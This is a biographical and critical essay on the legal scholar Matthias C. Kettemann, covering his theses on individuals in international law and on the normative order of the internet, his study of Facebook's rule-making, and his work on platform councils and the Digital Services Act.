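# Matthias C. Kettemann: career, research posts and advisory work

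## Studies in Graz, Geneva and Harvard, and a doctorate on individuals in international law

Matthias C. Kettemann is a legal scholar who works on international law and the rules of the internet. Since autumn 2021 he has been professor of innovation, theory and philosophy of law at the University of Innsbruck in Austria. He also leads research at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research | Hans-Bredow-Institut (HBI) in Hamburg and the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. HIIG's profile *Matthias C. Kettemann, Prof. Dr. LL.M. (Harvard)* lists all three posts as current.

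### International law, internet governance and the route to a chair

International law is the law between states. They make it mainly through treaties and custom, which is practice they follow because they regard it as binding. It also gives individuals some rights and duties. For example, human rights treaties protect people against their own government, and an international court can try a person for war crimes. But for most of its history, a person wronged by a foreign state had no claim of their own under international law. Their home state decided whether to take up the case or drop it.

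Internet governance is the making of shared rules, standards and procedures for the internet by states, companies, technical bodies and civil society. Treaties play a small part. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit body in California, coordinates the domain name system, and much else rests on soft law, meaning declarations, principles and guidelines that are not legally binding but still shape conduct. Many of these rules come out of multistakeholder processes, in which governments, companies, civil society, technical experts and academics take part. The Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting under the United Nations, works this way and makes no binding decisions.

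A lawyer who wants a professorship in Austria or Germany traditionally writes two theses, one for the doctorate and another, some years later, for the habilitation. The habilitation also involves an examination and brings the venia legendi, the formal authorisation to teach named subjects. A scholar with this authorisation may use the title Privatdozent, as HBI explained in *Matthias Kettemann Germany's First Privat Lecturer in Internet Law* (2019), but still needs a university to offer a chair. Kettemann wrote his doctoral thesis in Graz and his habilitation thesis in Frankfurt.

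### Graz, Geneva and Harvard

Kettemann studied law in Graz and Geneva, then at Harvard Law School as a Fulbright and Boas Scholar, where he took the LL.M., a postgraduate law degree, in 2010. He received his doctorate from the University of Graz in 2012. *Kettemann, Matthias C*, a profile from UNU-CRIS, a research institute of the United Nations University, gives the same years for both degrees as HBI's biography. Neither of them dates his first law degree or his stay in Geneva, and the University of Innsbruck's *Univ.-Prof. Mag. Dr. Matthias C. Kettemann, LL.M. (Harvard)* doesn't either. The earliest entries in his list of publications, the *Schriftenverzeichnis*, are short pieces from 2003 in the Austrian law journal *juridikum*. In 2004 he wrote there about France's import ban on Red Bull.

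One of Kettemann's Harvard papers dealt with American prosecutors charging teenagers for sending sexual pictures of themselves, when Europe had practically no such cases. His blog posts of August 2012, among them *A victory for online anonymity in South Korea*, describe his argument that, starting from human dignity, there is no ground for prosecuting the teenager who sent the picture. The American cases troubled him because the law treated the person it ought to protect as the offender.

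From 2006 to 2013 Kettemann taught and did research at the Graz Institute of International Law and International Relations. His doctoral supervisor, Wolfgang Benedek, worked there on human rights and trade law. In the preface to *The Normative Order of the Internet* (2020), Kettemann credits Benedek with drawing him to human rights online early in his career. Well before the doctorate, the two edited a volume on internet governance with Veronika Bauer (2008) and one on human security in peace operations with Markus Möstl (2010). Kettemann and Benedek also started a lecture programme at Graz, the "Focal Point on Internet Governance and Human Rights". The University of Graz's *Internet und Menschenrecht* mentions the programme in its report of a guest lecture on Austrian internet policy.

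Benedek's influence shows in the vocabulary too. At a workshop he and Kettemann organised in Graz in October 2013, Benedek described international law as undergoing a "humanization", in which it increasingly reflects people's interests (University of Graz, *Unrecht geht alle etwas an*). Morawa (2018), in a book review, connects the word, which Benedek did not coin, with Antônio Cançado Trindade, a judge of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Kettemann tried applying this existing idea to a field that few international lawyers had looked at.

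### The argument of the thesis

Graz conferred the doctorate on 11 July 2012. The same day, Kettemann (2012) published nine key findings from the thesis in *Towards an Increased Role of Individuals in International Law*. The thesis had the main title "Revisiting the Interposition of States Between Individuals and International Law", and its subtitle named internet law as a particular focus. He was already preparing the manuscript for a publisher, and on 31 December Kettemann (2012) announced the resulting book from Eleven International in *As 2012 winds down, time to reflect on the future of individuals*. So *The Future of Individuals in International Law* (2012) is the thesis under a shorter title, and the publisher's abstract follows the nine findings closely. The publisher dates the book to 2012, while Kettemann's own list and a library record for *The future of individuals in international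 law* (2013) give 2013. He had already published an essay with the same main title in 2008, in a collection of work by young Graz researchers.

The argument begins with what Kettemann calls interposition, meaning that states stand between individuals and international law. States negotiate the rules and, in most fields, decide whether anyone can rely on them. Kettemann objects to this only when it is the default and nobody checks it against the needs of the particular field. He thinks the default leads to inconsistent doctrine and to rules that are less effective and less legitimate than they could be.

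Kettemann replaces the default with a functional test, which identifies the purpose of a body of international law and then gives states and individuals whatever roles serve that purpose best. The purpose comes from the "needs" of the international community, a notion he takes from the International Court of Justice. It echoes a 1949 advisory opinion, in which the Court reasoned from the community's needs that the United Nations could bring claims in its own name without being a state. For Kettemann, those needs amount to protecting individuals, "the central and ultimate end of all international law". The 1949 opinion does not go so far, and a government that thinks international law exists mainly to keep the peace between states could accept the test and still reject most of his conclusions.

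The case study is internet law, which was young enough that no actor had a settled claim to run it. Kettemann finds in it a "post-interposition regime" marked by multistakeholder participation, norms outside the classic treaty form, and what he calls disintermediation, the removal of go-betweens. In posts from August 2012, he applied the test to the domain name system, after China's *People's Daily* had called on the United States to hand over control of the internet to the world. He first asked what the system was for, which in his view was a stable, working network that respects human rights. ICANN by and large delivered this, so he saw no need for a treaty, except that he thought protecting human rights online did need international oversight.

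Kettemann concludes that the model can be generalized and that other fields should adopt it, because the results in internet law were "largely legitimate and broadly effective". States would still provide the framework and the legal recourse, and they would remain intermediaries where the test shows that individuals are safer that way. He also expects "resovereignization", states taking back control, to keep working against this change.

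### Who can invoke the law in a shutdown?

In January 2011 the Egyptian authorities shut down the internet. Kettemann (2012) wrote in *Are there human rights protections gaps online?* that one motive was to stop civil society and the opposition from coordinating meetings. A student in Cairo who lost their connection that week would have a strong case on the substance. Kettemann treats internet access as a precondition for meaningfully using the right of assembly and, in *Das Grundrecht auf Internet ist ein Menschenrecht* (2015), the rights of communication. A state that restricts access must therefore have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and must act proportionately. Cutting off a whole country would very probably be disproportionate.

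It is much less clear where the student could take this case. Egypt is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but has not joined the protocol that lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. The student could write to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. Benedek wrote a 32-page guide to this procedure in 1992, according to his *Schriftenverzeichnis* (2023). The Commission can find a violation and recommend a remedy, but it cannot compel one. A student in Vienna, by contrast, could try the Austrian courts, then bring Austria before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and win a binding judgment.

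Both students have the right, but what they can do with it depends on which treaties their governments have signed. Either student could argue for a principle against shutdowns at the Internet Governance Forum, and might even win support, but the Forum cannot order a government to switch the network back on. "Disintermediation" here covers both a say in making the rules and the power to invoke them. By 2012 internet governance had gone a long way towards giving people the first, but for the second they still relied on treaties that states had written and were free not to join. Kettemann implicitly accepts this by making it a condition that states provide legal recourse, though the condition does not give the Cairo student any.

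### From one field to all of international law

Kettemann picked internet law partly because it was largely free of entrenched roles, which makes it useful to study but hard to generalise from. In trade or disarmament, states have been in charge for generations and would have to agree to accept a smaller role. It is also impossible to tell from a single case how much open participation, rather than other factors, kept the early internet running. Kettemann himself mentioned one such factor in his August 2012 posts, the US government's restraint in using its supervisory powers over ICANN.

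Other lawyers read even the single case differently. Uerpmann-Wittzack (2009), in *Internetvölkerrecht*, describes the main aim of international internet law as sufficient and reliable communication services for everyone, and includes in the field states' human rights duties to protect people. On that reading, the state guarantees the whole arrangement, so the regime is far from having moved past the state.

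In two chapters from 2008, Kettemann had also examined investment law, under which foreign investors can often take a state to arbitration without help from their home governments. This seems better evidence that private parties can hold international claims of their own. But investors have those claims because states wrote them into binding treaties, so investment law supports the goal of the thesis but not its proposed means, informal norms and self-regulation.

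In *Beyond Human Rights*, Anne Peters gives a rival account of the individual's status that draws on a much wider range of law. Peters finds individual rights in extradition treaties, double taxation agreements, transport and intellectual property treaties and the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, and individual duties in international criminal law. If Peters is right, individuals have been gaining status in many fields at once, through the ordinary treaty-making that Kettemann wanted to get beyond. *The International Legal Personality of the Individual* (2018) addresses the prior question of what makes anyone a legal person in international law. It distinguishes four main theories and then examines how the existing rules treat individuals. Kettemann's functional test is mostly about who ought to have which role, so it will not persuade a reader who thinks that only existing rules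 can settle the matter.

The generalisation also depends on the finding that internet law's results were largely legitimate. Two years later, in *The Internet Has a Constitution*, Kettemann (2014) wrote that governance institutions with substantial authority were "not yet sufficiently legitimized". The two statements are compatible, since weak institutions may produce good norms, but the later one makes internet law a less convincing model for other fields. The post that announced the book also reported the collapse of a UN telecommunications conference in Dubai, where states that wanted more sovereign control had clashed with defenders of the existing system. The book makes a good case for asking, field by field, whether the state needs to be at the centre, but it gives much less reason to expect the same answer in every field.

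### The handbook and "Grotius goes Google"

Kettemann's next book with Benedek builds on the kind of law that gave the student in Vienna a remedy. The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, published their *Freedom of Expression and the Internet* in 2014 (192 pages) and a revised second edition in 2020 (235 pages). The first edition also appeared in French, Ukrainian and Turkish. In *Version française de notre livre sur la liberté d'expression sur Internet publié* (2015), Kettemann explains that the book's approach is based on the Convention and the case law of the Strasbourg court. As in the thesis, the individual is at the centre, but the book relies on the conventional means of a treaty, a court and a state that has to answer for its actions.

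"Grotius goes Google" makes a similar argument. Kettemann used the title, a nod to the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, first for a conference paper on internet governance and customary law and then for a German essay that opened a debate on the blog *Völkerrechtsblog* in May 2014. "Grotius goes Google" (Kettemann 2014) starts with a telegraph treaty that Austria, Prussia, Bavaria and Saxony concluded in 1850. The treaty required operators to forward telegrams as fast as possible, opened the service to everyone, provided for censorship in the public interest and obliged offices to keep the original dispatches for two years. It therefore already covered net neutrality, access, censorship and data retention, and Kettemann concludes that the internet poses no fundamentally new problems for international law.

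The first two of the essay's five theses are the most relevant to shutdowns. Kettemann argues that the integrity of the internet, meaning that it stays secure, stable and working, is in the global public interest. A state that physically controls cables or exchange points therefore has, in his view, only a custodian's sovereignty over them, with duties to protect the network. He derives these duties partly from human rights, since people need a network to communicate, and partly from custom and general principles such as the duty of states to cooperate. This strengthens the legal case against what Egypt did, but it does not give the Cairo student a court in which to bring a claim.

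In the other theses, Kettemann writes that the state is not going away and has to stand up for its citizens' rights, because trusting large social networks and search companies is not enough. Multistakeholderism, which the thesis had counted among the strengths of internet law, has become a "golden calf" in need of slaughter, by which he means that scholars should ask in each case what legitimacy such a process confers. International law sets the limits within which internet governance takes place, and he calls it the internet's *ius necessarium*, the law it cannot do without. Golia, Kettemann and Kunz (2021), introducing a journal issue on international law and the internet, still called it "an open question" how international law can play that part alongside the rules that companies and mixed bodies keep producing. Kettemann had been in Frankfurt since October 2013, and he mentions in the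 essay that he was working there on the custodian's exact duties and their place in a "normative order of the internet", the subject of his habilitation.

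## Frankfurt, 2014 to 2020: a habilitation on the rules of the internet

Kettemann worked on his habilitation thesis for about five years, most of them on a postdoctoral fellowship at Goethe University Frankfurt that ran from 2014 to 2018. He submitted the thesis to the Faculty of Law in November 2018, and in June 2019 the faculty granted him the venia legendi for international law, internet law and legal theory. Kettemann gives these dates in the preface to *The Normative Order of the Internet*, his 2020 Oxford University Press book based on the thesis. Stefan Kadelbach, who teaches public, European and international law in Frankfurt, advised him on the thesis. Thomas Vesting, a professor of media law and legal theory there, wrote the second assessment. Kettemann thinks publicly funded research on the internet should be open to everyone, and a Leibniz Association fund paid to make the book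 free to read online.

### What Frankfurt meant by a normative order

The fellowship came from the Cluster of Excellence "The Formation of Normative Orders", an interdisciplinary research group funded by the German Research Foundation. The philosopher Rainer Forst and the legal theorist Klaus Günther coordinated it. They define a normative order as the norms and values that people use to justify the basic structure of a society, above all who holds political power and who gets basic goods. A country's normative order includes its tax code, the belief that richer people should pay more, and the arguments for and against that belief.

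A norm in this sense is a reason for acting that is presented as binding on the person it addresses, whether or not it is legally binding. The Frankfurt group thinks that every normative order rests on "justification narratives", shared accounts of what the order is for, and that people can challenge these accounts. Forst derives a right to justification from this, meaning that people should not have to live under rules that can't be adequately justified to them.

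Kettemann applies the idea to all the rules that shape how people use and develop the internet. His doctoral thesis had asked who should have a say in international law, and he now asks how a great many existing rules, made by very different actors, fit together. He thinks the rules are already there and that lawyers have failed to see the order in them, so he doesn't propose a treaty or a new international organisation.

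Kettemann needs a test for which rules belong to the order, since almost everything people do now has some connection to the internet. He requires a connection that is more than trivial and that concerns how people ought to act. In a contract for internet access, the clause on when to pay falls outside the order, while a clause that lets the provider slow down certain downloads falls inside it. Buying a smart fridge also falls outside, but rules on how the manufacturer must stop hackers from using the fridge to send spam are part of the order.

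### Three sources of rules

Kettemann condenses the theory into seven main theses. He first claims that the order exists and that it combines national, regional and international rules made by public and private bodies. He then claims that it is a legal order whose norms come from international law, national law and a third category, which he calls tertium norms. This category includes technical standards, soft law and companies' terms of service.

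People encounter tertium norms more often than any other kind. Someone who opens a messaging app in Vienna relies on Austrian and international law in the background, but protocols and the company's rules determine most of what they can do in the app. A theory of internet law limited to treaties and statutes would miss much of what governs them.

Kettemann also wants values to steer technology. He rejects the argument that a rule must take a certain form because the technology requires it, and he wants standard-setters to work within human rights and international law. But he writes both that values do determine how the technology develops and that they must influence standard-setting. A reader can easily accept the second claim and still doubt the first. To show that courts can still restrain private rules, he cites a Berlin court that struck down several of Facebook's terms in early 2018,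 including a default setting that let chat partners see a user's location. The ruling is good evidence about contracts, but it doesn't show whether human rights had any influence on the underlying protocols.

### Froth, friction and fractures

Kettemann has three words for the ways in which the order is untidy. "Froth" means that several rules cover the same situation and nothing indicates which one to prefer. In a 2020 working paper summarising the book, he gives the example of declarations of internet principles. He counts 18 declarations on 22 issues, whose drafters did not refer back to language that others had already agreed.

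"Friction" is a real conflict between rules. In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, and the dispute continued in American courts until 2006. "Fractures" are deeper splits that threaten the order as a whole. Russia, China and several other states want more government control over the internet, and states disagree about how the UN Charter's rules on force apply to cyberattacks. Kettemann also includes the loss of trust after mass surveillance by Germany and by the "Five Eyes", an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries.

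He still expects the network to hold together, because its technical features, the "invariants", pull it back towards being one internet, and because the law can turn these features into norms. Daniel Lambach had written that a much more destructive kind of fragmentation was possible, though not imminent. Kettemann (2019) replied in *How an online order fights fragmentation* that the internet "will not break apart".

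Part of this confidence comes from what he calls self-learning normativity. The order contains rules about making rules, and people can check each new norm against the existing norms, the order's values and its purpose. Norms that fit catch on and the rest fade. Kettemann compares this to machine learning, with the existing norms as the data from which an algorithm infers a pattern instead of following rules written by a programmer. But a learning algorithm corrects itself against a measure of error, and it is less clear who corrects the internet's rules.

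The idea does let him predict that attempts to set norms against the order's key principles will fail. His example is a code of conduct for information security, proposed by China, Russia and others, that found little support. Data localisation laws, which make companies store data inside a country, are a harder case. They clash with the principle of an unfragmented internet, but states have passed them anyway. Kettemann describes them as a challenge to the order and accepts that norms which don't conform are still part of it. So the prediction seems to work better for declarations, which need others' agreement, than for national laws, which a government can enforce on its own.

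### From a mailing list into national law

Kettemann uses a technical standard on anonymity as one example of how rules spread. Engineers who want devices to connect to a network without revealing a permanent identifier could take the idea to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. They would post a draft to a public mailing list, where anyone can read it and object.

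The working group decides by "rough consensus" rather than a formal vote. Under the IETF's 1998 guidelines, this means that more than 51 percent must agree, but not everyone. If the group reaches consensus, the IETF publishes the standard in a series called Request for Comments (RFC), and engineers can improve it later. Kettemann rates this procedure highly because it is open, well documented and fairly quick to adapt.

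No state has acted on the anonymity standard so far, but manufacturers may already be building it into their products. Some norms of the order take effect this way, without any government adopting them. The traditional view is that a national court may apply an outside rule only if a national law provides for it. Kettemann thinks this requirement matters less than it used to, and he finds that courts apply tertium norms without formally accepting them as law. For example, a judge deciding whether a company took enough care with its users' data could treat the anonymity standard as a measure of good practice.

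He lists five ways for such norms to enter national law. They can apply automatically, apply once the state has consented, or apply informally. A legislator can also transpose them into national rules or refer to them. For example, if a data protection statute refers to the anonymity standard and requires companies to follow it, the text of the standard stays the same, but a company that ignores it now breaks the law. Some German statutes already refer to DIN standards, the country's industrial norms, in this way.

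### Can a standard be part of a legal order?

Until parliament legislates, a company that ignores the anonymity standard usually faces no fine or lawsuit. The only consequence may be that its devices work badly with everyone else's. Many lawyers would say that the threat of a fine or lawsuit is what distinguishes law from other rules, and that an order made up largely of standards and soft law is not a legal one.

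Kettemann answers that Germany undoubtedly has a legal order even though that order includes non-binding norms and DIN standards, so non-binding norms can't disqualify the internet's order. He also argues that standards and soft law help people know what to expect from each other and help sort out which rules apply, and that people by and large treat them as if they were law. He claims only that an RFC has some or most of the qualities of a full legal norm, provided that its making, content and application pass certain checks, including human rights checks.

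The German comparison only partly supports Kettemann's argument. In Germany, a constitution determines who may write a statute that refers to a DIN standard and who may apply that statute as a judge. Kettemann concedes that the internet's order has no central body to enforce it and that, unlike in a national system, most of its norms may be non-binding. Germany shows that a legal order can include some non-binding rules, but it doesn't follow that a set of mostly non-binding rules is a legal order.

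He also concedes that the order would fall short if measured against a state's constitution, and he proposes measuring it against its own standards instead, which makes the test much easier to pass. His best reply is that international law would fall short of a constitution too, and lawyers still call it law. But states accept treaties as binding, whereas following an IETF standard is voluntary.

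How much this matters depends on what one needs the word "legal" for. Kettemann writes that a clear line between binding and non-binding norms is impossible to draw and unhelpful, although nine pages earlier he sorts norms by whether they are formally binding. A scholar can map the internet's rules without a clear line, but a user who wants to sue needs one because the court will ask whether the rule they rely on is binding. The more useful part of the claim, that lawyers have to study standards together with statutes and treaties, holds even if we don't call the standards "legal".

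### Open participation among unequals

The final thesis is that the order is legitimate. Kettemann builds on the American international lawyer Thomas Franck, who held that a rule is legitimate if people feel a pull to comply because they believe it was made in the right way. To be legitimate, a norm specific to the internet must be made through a multistakeholder process, be clear enough for its purpose, and fit the order's principles and values.

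He takes most of these principles from a joint statement that governments, companies and civil society agreed on at NETmundial, a 2014 meeting in São Paulo. The principles include human rights, an unfragmented and secure internet, and open and accountable procedures. Kettemann calls the statement the most broadly accepted collection of such principles, and he discloses that he sat on the committee that prepared the meeting.

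Kettemann bases his philosophical argument on Jürgen Habermas. In Habermas's ideal discussion, every participant knows everything and has the same power, so whatever they agree on is legitimate. Kettemann knows that no such discussion exists and treats the inclusion of all relevant groups as the closest approximation. This approach gives states a larger role than one might expect from his earlier work, *The Future of Individuals in International Law*. He now writes that individuals, civil society groups and companies can't be the main source of legitimacy to the exclusion of states.

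A hypothetical example helps show how close the approximation is. An engineer at a large phone manufacturer and a worker at a small human rights group in Nairobi both care about the anonymity standard. The engineer follows the mailing list during working hours and travels to meetings at the company's expense, while the human rights worker reads the list at night. Both may post, but the engineer is far more likely to shape the text, and the human rights worker probably has more to lose if it turns out badly.

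Kettemann acknowledges that big countries, rich companies and specialists can take over an open process, and that some supposed civil society groups are fronts for governments. He writes that the IETF is only as inclusive as the world's unequal distribution of power allows, and that ICANN has fended off criticism partly because of its resources.

Kettemann illustrates the point about power with a story from Vienna, where officials numbered the houses in the early 1770s. The government told the public that this would help fight crime, but it mainly wanted more tax revenue and a better way to find recruits for the army. He concludes that creating order isn't good in itself and that we have to look at the real purpose behind it.

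His practical remedies are grants for attending meetings, training for underrepresented groups, and national forums where people can form a position before the international talks start. Grants would help the human rights worker in Nairobi. His more ambitious remedy is Forst's right to justification, which would work like a qualified veto against norms that nobody can justify to everyone affected. But the order has no central body to enforce it, so it is hard to see where the human rights worker would cast this veto.

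On Kettemann's own account, then, legitimacy depends on safeguards that exist in some places and not in others. That supports the claim that open processes tend to produce more legitimate rules than closed ones, which is weaker than the conclusion he draws. His conclusion has the least support in the case of terms of service. They are tertium norms, but a company can write them alone, so they don't come out of the multistakeholder process that is supposed to legitimate such norms. He does say that we should test the terms of powerful platforms critically, but that fits badly with a general finding that the order is legitimate.

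### Endorsements, and a second look in 2025

Much of the published praise for the book comes from people who were close to the work. The bookseller Schweitzer Online prints endorsements by Kadelbach, Vesting and Forst. An Australian bookshop adds Günther, Kettemann's doctoral supervisor Wolfgang Benedek, and Wolfgang Schulz, who directs HBI. Another endorser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford, comes from outside this circle. Vesting writes that a theory of normativity going back to Kant has to be rethought, which is almost word for word one of Kettemann's own theses. None of these endorsements is an independent review, and they are weak evidence of whether the theory convinces people who didn't already share its approach.

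Kettemann himself took a more critical look at this way of thinking with Anna Sophia Tiedeke in *Normativities, Normative Orders, and Pluralism* (2025), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Constitutionalism*. They examine attempts to apply constitutional ideas, such as rights and limits on power, to the digital world. They find that scholars make concepts rigid by lifting them out of their original context, mix up describing, defining and analysing, and leave out some norms altogether because of their assumptions. Kettemann and Tiedeke trace these problems to the scholars' failure to say what they take law and normativity to be.

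They aim this at a whole field, but some of it applies to the 2020 book. Kettemann had called the normative order both an empirical and a normative construct, and, as with values and technology, it isn't always clear which he means. He had also used "constitutionalization", a term rooted in the state, to describe how online rules become denser and more stable.

In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Digital Constitutionalism Rethought* (2025), Kettemann and Tiedeke prefer to treat digital constitutionalism as the study of "meta-norms" that develop between different normative systems. These are norms about other norms, such as which rule gives way in a conflict. Kettemann had already included this idea in his book, where he also insisted that many kinds of norm govern the internet, but the emphasis has changed. In 2020 he wrote that "a (or rather: the) normative order of the internet"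 had emerged. In 2025 he and Tiedeke write about normative orders in the plural and about what emerges within, between and across them. This seems easier to defend, since it doesn't require Chinese data laws, IETF standards and human rights treaties to share one purpose.

### Heidelberg, Jena and the Max Planck Institute

After receiving the venia legendi, Kettemann held two interim chairs. The University of Innsbruck lists them as the Chair of Public Law, International Law and Human Rights in Heidelberg, in the winter semester of 2019/20, and the Chair of International Law in Jena, from the summer of 2020 to the summer of 2021. In Heidelberg he also held the Hengstberger Professorship, which is devoted to basic and future questions of the rule of law. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Prof. Dr. Matthias C. Kettemann, LL.M. (Harvard)* lists both interim chairs as visiting professorships.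 The author's note in Kettemann's working paper uses the more exact German term *Vertretungsprofessor*, someone who fills a chair temporarily.

At the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law and International Law, also in Heidelberg, he headed the section on the internet and ran a project with Raffaela Kunz. They issued a call for papers for a special issue of the institute's journal and for an edited volume, which Nomos published in 2022 as *Digital Transformations in Public International Law*. According to the institute's *International Law and the Internet*, they asked how the internet has changed international law and its scholarship, and whether international law helps to hold the internet together or to split it. They also asked how international law and the internet affect the balance of power between the Global South and the Global North, including who takes part in making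 norms and whose scholarship dominates the field.

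## Leading research on platform rules and automated decisions in Hamburg and Berlin

Kettemann's Frankfurt theory treated companies' terms of service as part of a legal order, but he had not yet watched a company write them. He got the chance at HBI in Hamburg, which studies changes in media and public communication. Several of his projects involve both HBI and HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet's effects on society. HBI's director, Wolfgang Schulz, is also a director of HIIG and a professor of media law at the University of Hamburg.

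### The two posts

Kettemann was working on a study by the Leibniz Institute for Media Research (HBI) by July 2019, though the institute's staff page gives no starting date for him. By January 2020 he was head of its research programme on how rules emerge in online spaces. The staff page, last updated in September 2026, has "Co-Head" in the heading but "heads" in the text. "Co-Head" is probably more exact, since he shared the post with his colleague Jan-Hinrik Schmidt in 2020. He also leads HBI's research group on opinion formation.

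His start in Berlin is harder to date. HIIG's *The Public International Law of the Internet* describes a project that has run since July 2014 without outside funding, and HIIG now names Kettemann as its contact. But Ingolf Pernice, a constitutional lawyer who helped found HIIG, gave most of the early talks and wrote most of the early publications. Kettemann first appears in the publication list in 2020, as co-author of an article with Anna Sophia Tiedeke, so he arrived after the project began.

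Kettemann also became head of the research group described on HIIG's page *Globaler Konstitutionalismus und das Internet*. Its members wanted to turn principles such as human dignity, democracy and the separation of powers into institutions that work beyond the state. They started from the individual rather than from states, as Kettemann had in his doctoral thesis. The page lists Pernice as a retired research director. It also includes talks by Kettemann up to July 2025, so his present title, head of research for "New Technologies and the Future of Law", seems fairly recent. According to HIIG's *New Technologies and the Future of Law*, his team now asks who should make rules for artificial intelligence, brain–computer interfaces and quantum technologies, and when.

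### A week with Facebook's rule-makers

Lawyers use the term "private ordering" for companies making and enforcing their own rules. When Facebook deletes a post, it usually relies on its own Community Standards, not a statute. In *Setting Rules for 2.7 Billion*, Kettemann and Schulz (2020) asked who writes these standards, what the writers aim to achieve and how they work. Kettemann sat in on meetings of Facebook's Product Policy team for a week in late August 2019 and joined more meetings and interviews online that autumn. He and Schulz collected 751 notes on 15 concurrent rule changes. Tiedeke helped with the research, and Stephan Dreyer, another HBI researcher, commented on the paper.

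If moderators kept seeing a new insult that Facebook's hate speech rules didn't cover, a coordinator would raise it at the Product Policy Forum, a meeting of about 30 employees at headquarters and 75 in other offices. A working group would then talk to civil society groups and academics, while Facebook's own researchers summarised the literature. The proposal would go back to the Forum, and if the Forum adopted it, moderators would get new training materials.

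Kettemann and Schulz found that the team was building a largely separate set of rules for public communication. "We are making rules up", one employee said. Team members argued from existing policies and wanted rules to be consistent and simple enough for moderators to apply. They rarely drew on state law, and Kettemann did not see anyone in a working group cite a specific human rights norm, not even people who had experience with human rights documents. This is awkward for his own theory, which treats private rules as legitimate only if they fit human rights. Facebook's rules might still have met that standard, but nobody checked whether they did in the meetings he attended.

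He also never heard anyone use a commercial argument for or against a rule. That is weak evidence that money didn't matter, because the employees knew he was watching. Kettemann and Schulz add that employees may have internalised commercial aims or discussed them elsewhere. The two researchers also could not tell when Facebook's top management stepped in. They noticed that the team went back to outside groups that had been helpful before, which could favour people who care more about individual freedoms than about social rights.

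HBI paid for the study. Facebook read the paper before publication to look for confidential information and did not ask for anything to be removed. Under the agreement with Facebook, other researchers cannot see the notes, so nobody can check how Kettemann and Schulz interpreted them. The two researchers call the result a snapshot and do not generalise from it. The evidence is still unusual because most earlier research looked at how platforms apply their rules rather than how they write them.

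### Banning a president

Private ordering became a political issue in January 2021, when platforms suspended the accounts of Donald Trump and some of his supporters. For *Can Platforms Cancel Politicians?*, Kettemann and Fertmann (2022) asked more than 30 researchers in 15 countries nine questions about the reactions in their countries and what would happen in a similar case there. Martin Fertmann also worked with Kettemann on platform councils.

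The German chancellor and the Finnish prime minister called the suspensions problematic, and officials in France and Hungary spoke of private censorship. Yet none of the 15 countries had a law that required social networks to carry official information, and most had no specific rules on how platforms may treat politicians. Kettemann and Fertmann thought that a European politician who behaved like Trump after losing an election would rightly be banned too. The country reports are short and come from only a few researchers each, so they are better evidence of gaps in the law than of public opinion.

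Whether a user can overturn a platform's decision in court depends a good deal on the country. Kettemann and Schulz write that American courts regularly reject lawsuits over deleted posts, mostly because a federal statute protects platforms from liability. A growing number of German courts had decided that Facebook generally could not remove lawful opinions, or at least had to treat its users equally. Kettemann and Tiedeke compared the two countries in an article on whether users can sue to have content restored.

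### How a platform council would work

Courts hear only a few disputes, usually after the event. Kettemann has therefore spent several years on another idea, the platform council or social media council. This is a body of experts or citizens that brings outside interests into a platform's decisions. He takes the model from German broadcasting, where councils represent the public in decisions about programmes. Hans Bredow, the broadcasting pioneer after whom HBI is named, proposed such a council about 75 years ago.

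Kettemann and Fertmann (2021), in *Platform-Proofing Democracy*, suggest a council that both handles complaints and helps write a platform's rules. For example, a platform might rank a Hamburg woman's posts about a demonstration lower without telling her, so that hardly anyone sees them. The council could not look into every such complaint, but it could take hers as a leading case, propose a change to the ranking rules and later report whether the platform had made it. Kettemann and Fertmann consider outside involvement especially important for hidden measures like this one, and they want researchers to have the data to check the platform's response.

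Kettemann and Schulz then tested the idea against experience from other regions in a 2022–2023 project funded by the German foundation Stiftung Mercator. According to HIIG, 35 researchers from six continents worked in regional "research clinics" on Africa, the Americas, Asia-Pacific and Europe. In their summary in *Platform://Democracy*, Kettemann and Schulz (2023) reject a single model. A larger council may be more legitimate but has more difficulty reaching decisions, and a global one can lose touch with local ways of speaking. They favour "regulated self-regulation", in which states set a framework and platforms organise the council within it. They would also like an international commission on human rights online, modelled on the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe's members on constitutional questions.

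They acknowledge the objections. A company could use a council just for appearances, and a weak council could confuse people about who is responsible or take authority away from state regulators. Members may misjudge an algorithm if they lack technical knowledge, and understanding it properly requires information that the platform wants to keep confidential.

Another difficulty is who can abolish the council. Twitter disbanded its Trust and Safety Council after a change of ownership, which suggests that a company's council lasts only as long as the owner wants it. A council set up by law would be safer from the owner but more exposed to the government, and the council should protect the government's critics, among others. Germany's plans for applying EU platform law included a council set up by parliament to advise the national regulator, and Kettemann and Schulz recommended watching it closely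 as a test case. That seems right, because they found little evidence on how best to build a council. The project collected expert analyses and did not run a trial, so it suggests that councils are worth trying but does not show that they improve decisions.

### From the NetzDG to the Digital Services Act

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) of 2017 required large social networks to remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other illegal posts within a week. Networks that systematically failed to do so risked fines of up to 50 million euros. Critics worried that companies would delete lawful posts as a precaution. In 2019 Schulz, Kettemann and Amélie Heldt edited a collection of five HBI expert opinions on the law's problems and potential.

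The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, covers the whole EU and is more about procedure. A platform that removes a post or makes it less visible must give the user reasons and a way to complain, and the user can also go to an independent dispute settlement body. The largest platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", for example to elections or children. The DSA mostly leaves other laws to define what is illegal.

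Kettemann's main contribution here is a German legal commentary on the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, which he edited with Tobias Mast, Dreyer and Schulz in 2024. Lawyers use such commentaries to look up what each article of a law means. The four editors co-wrote the introduction of more than 100 pages, according to HIIG, and Kettemann co-wrote the chapters on Articles 27 and 38. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria by which they recommend content, and Article 38 requires the largest ones to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user. If the woman in Hamburg wanted to know why hardly anyone sees her posts, she could use these articles to learn something about the general criteria, though not necessarily about her own case.

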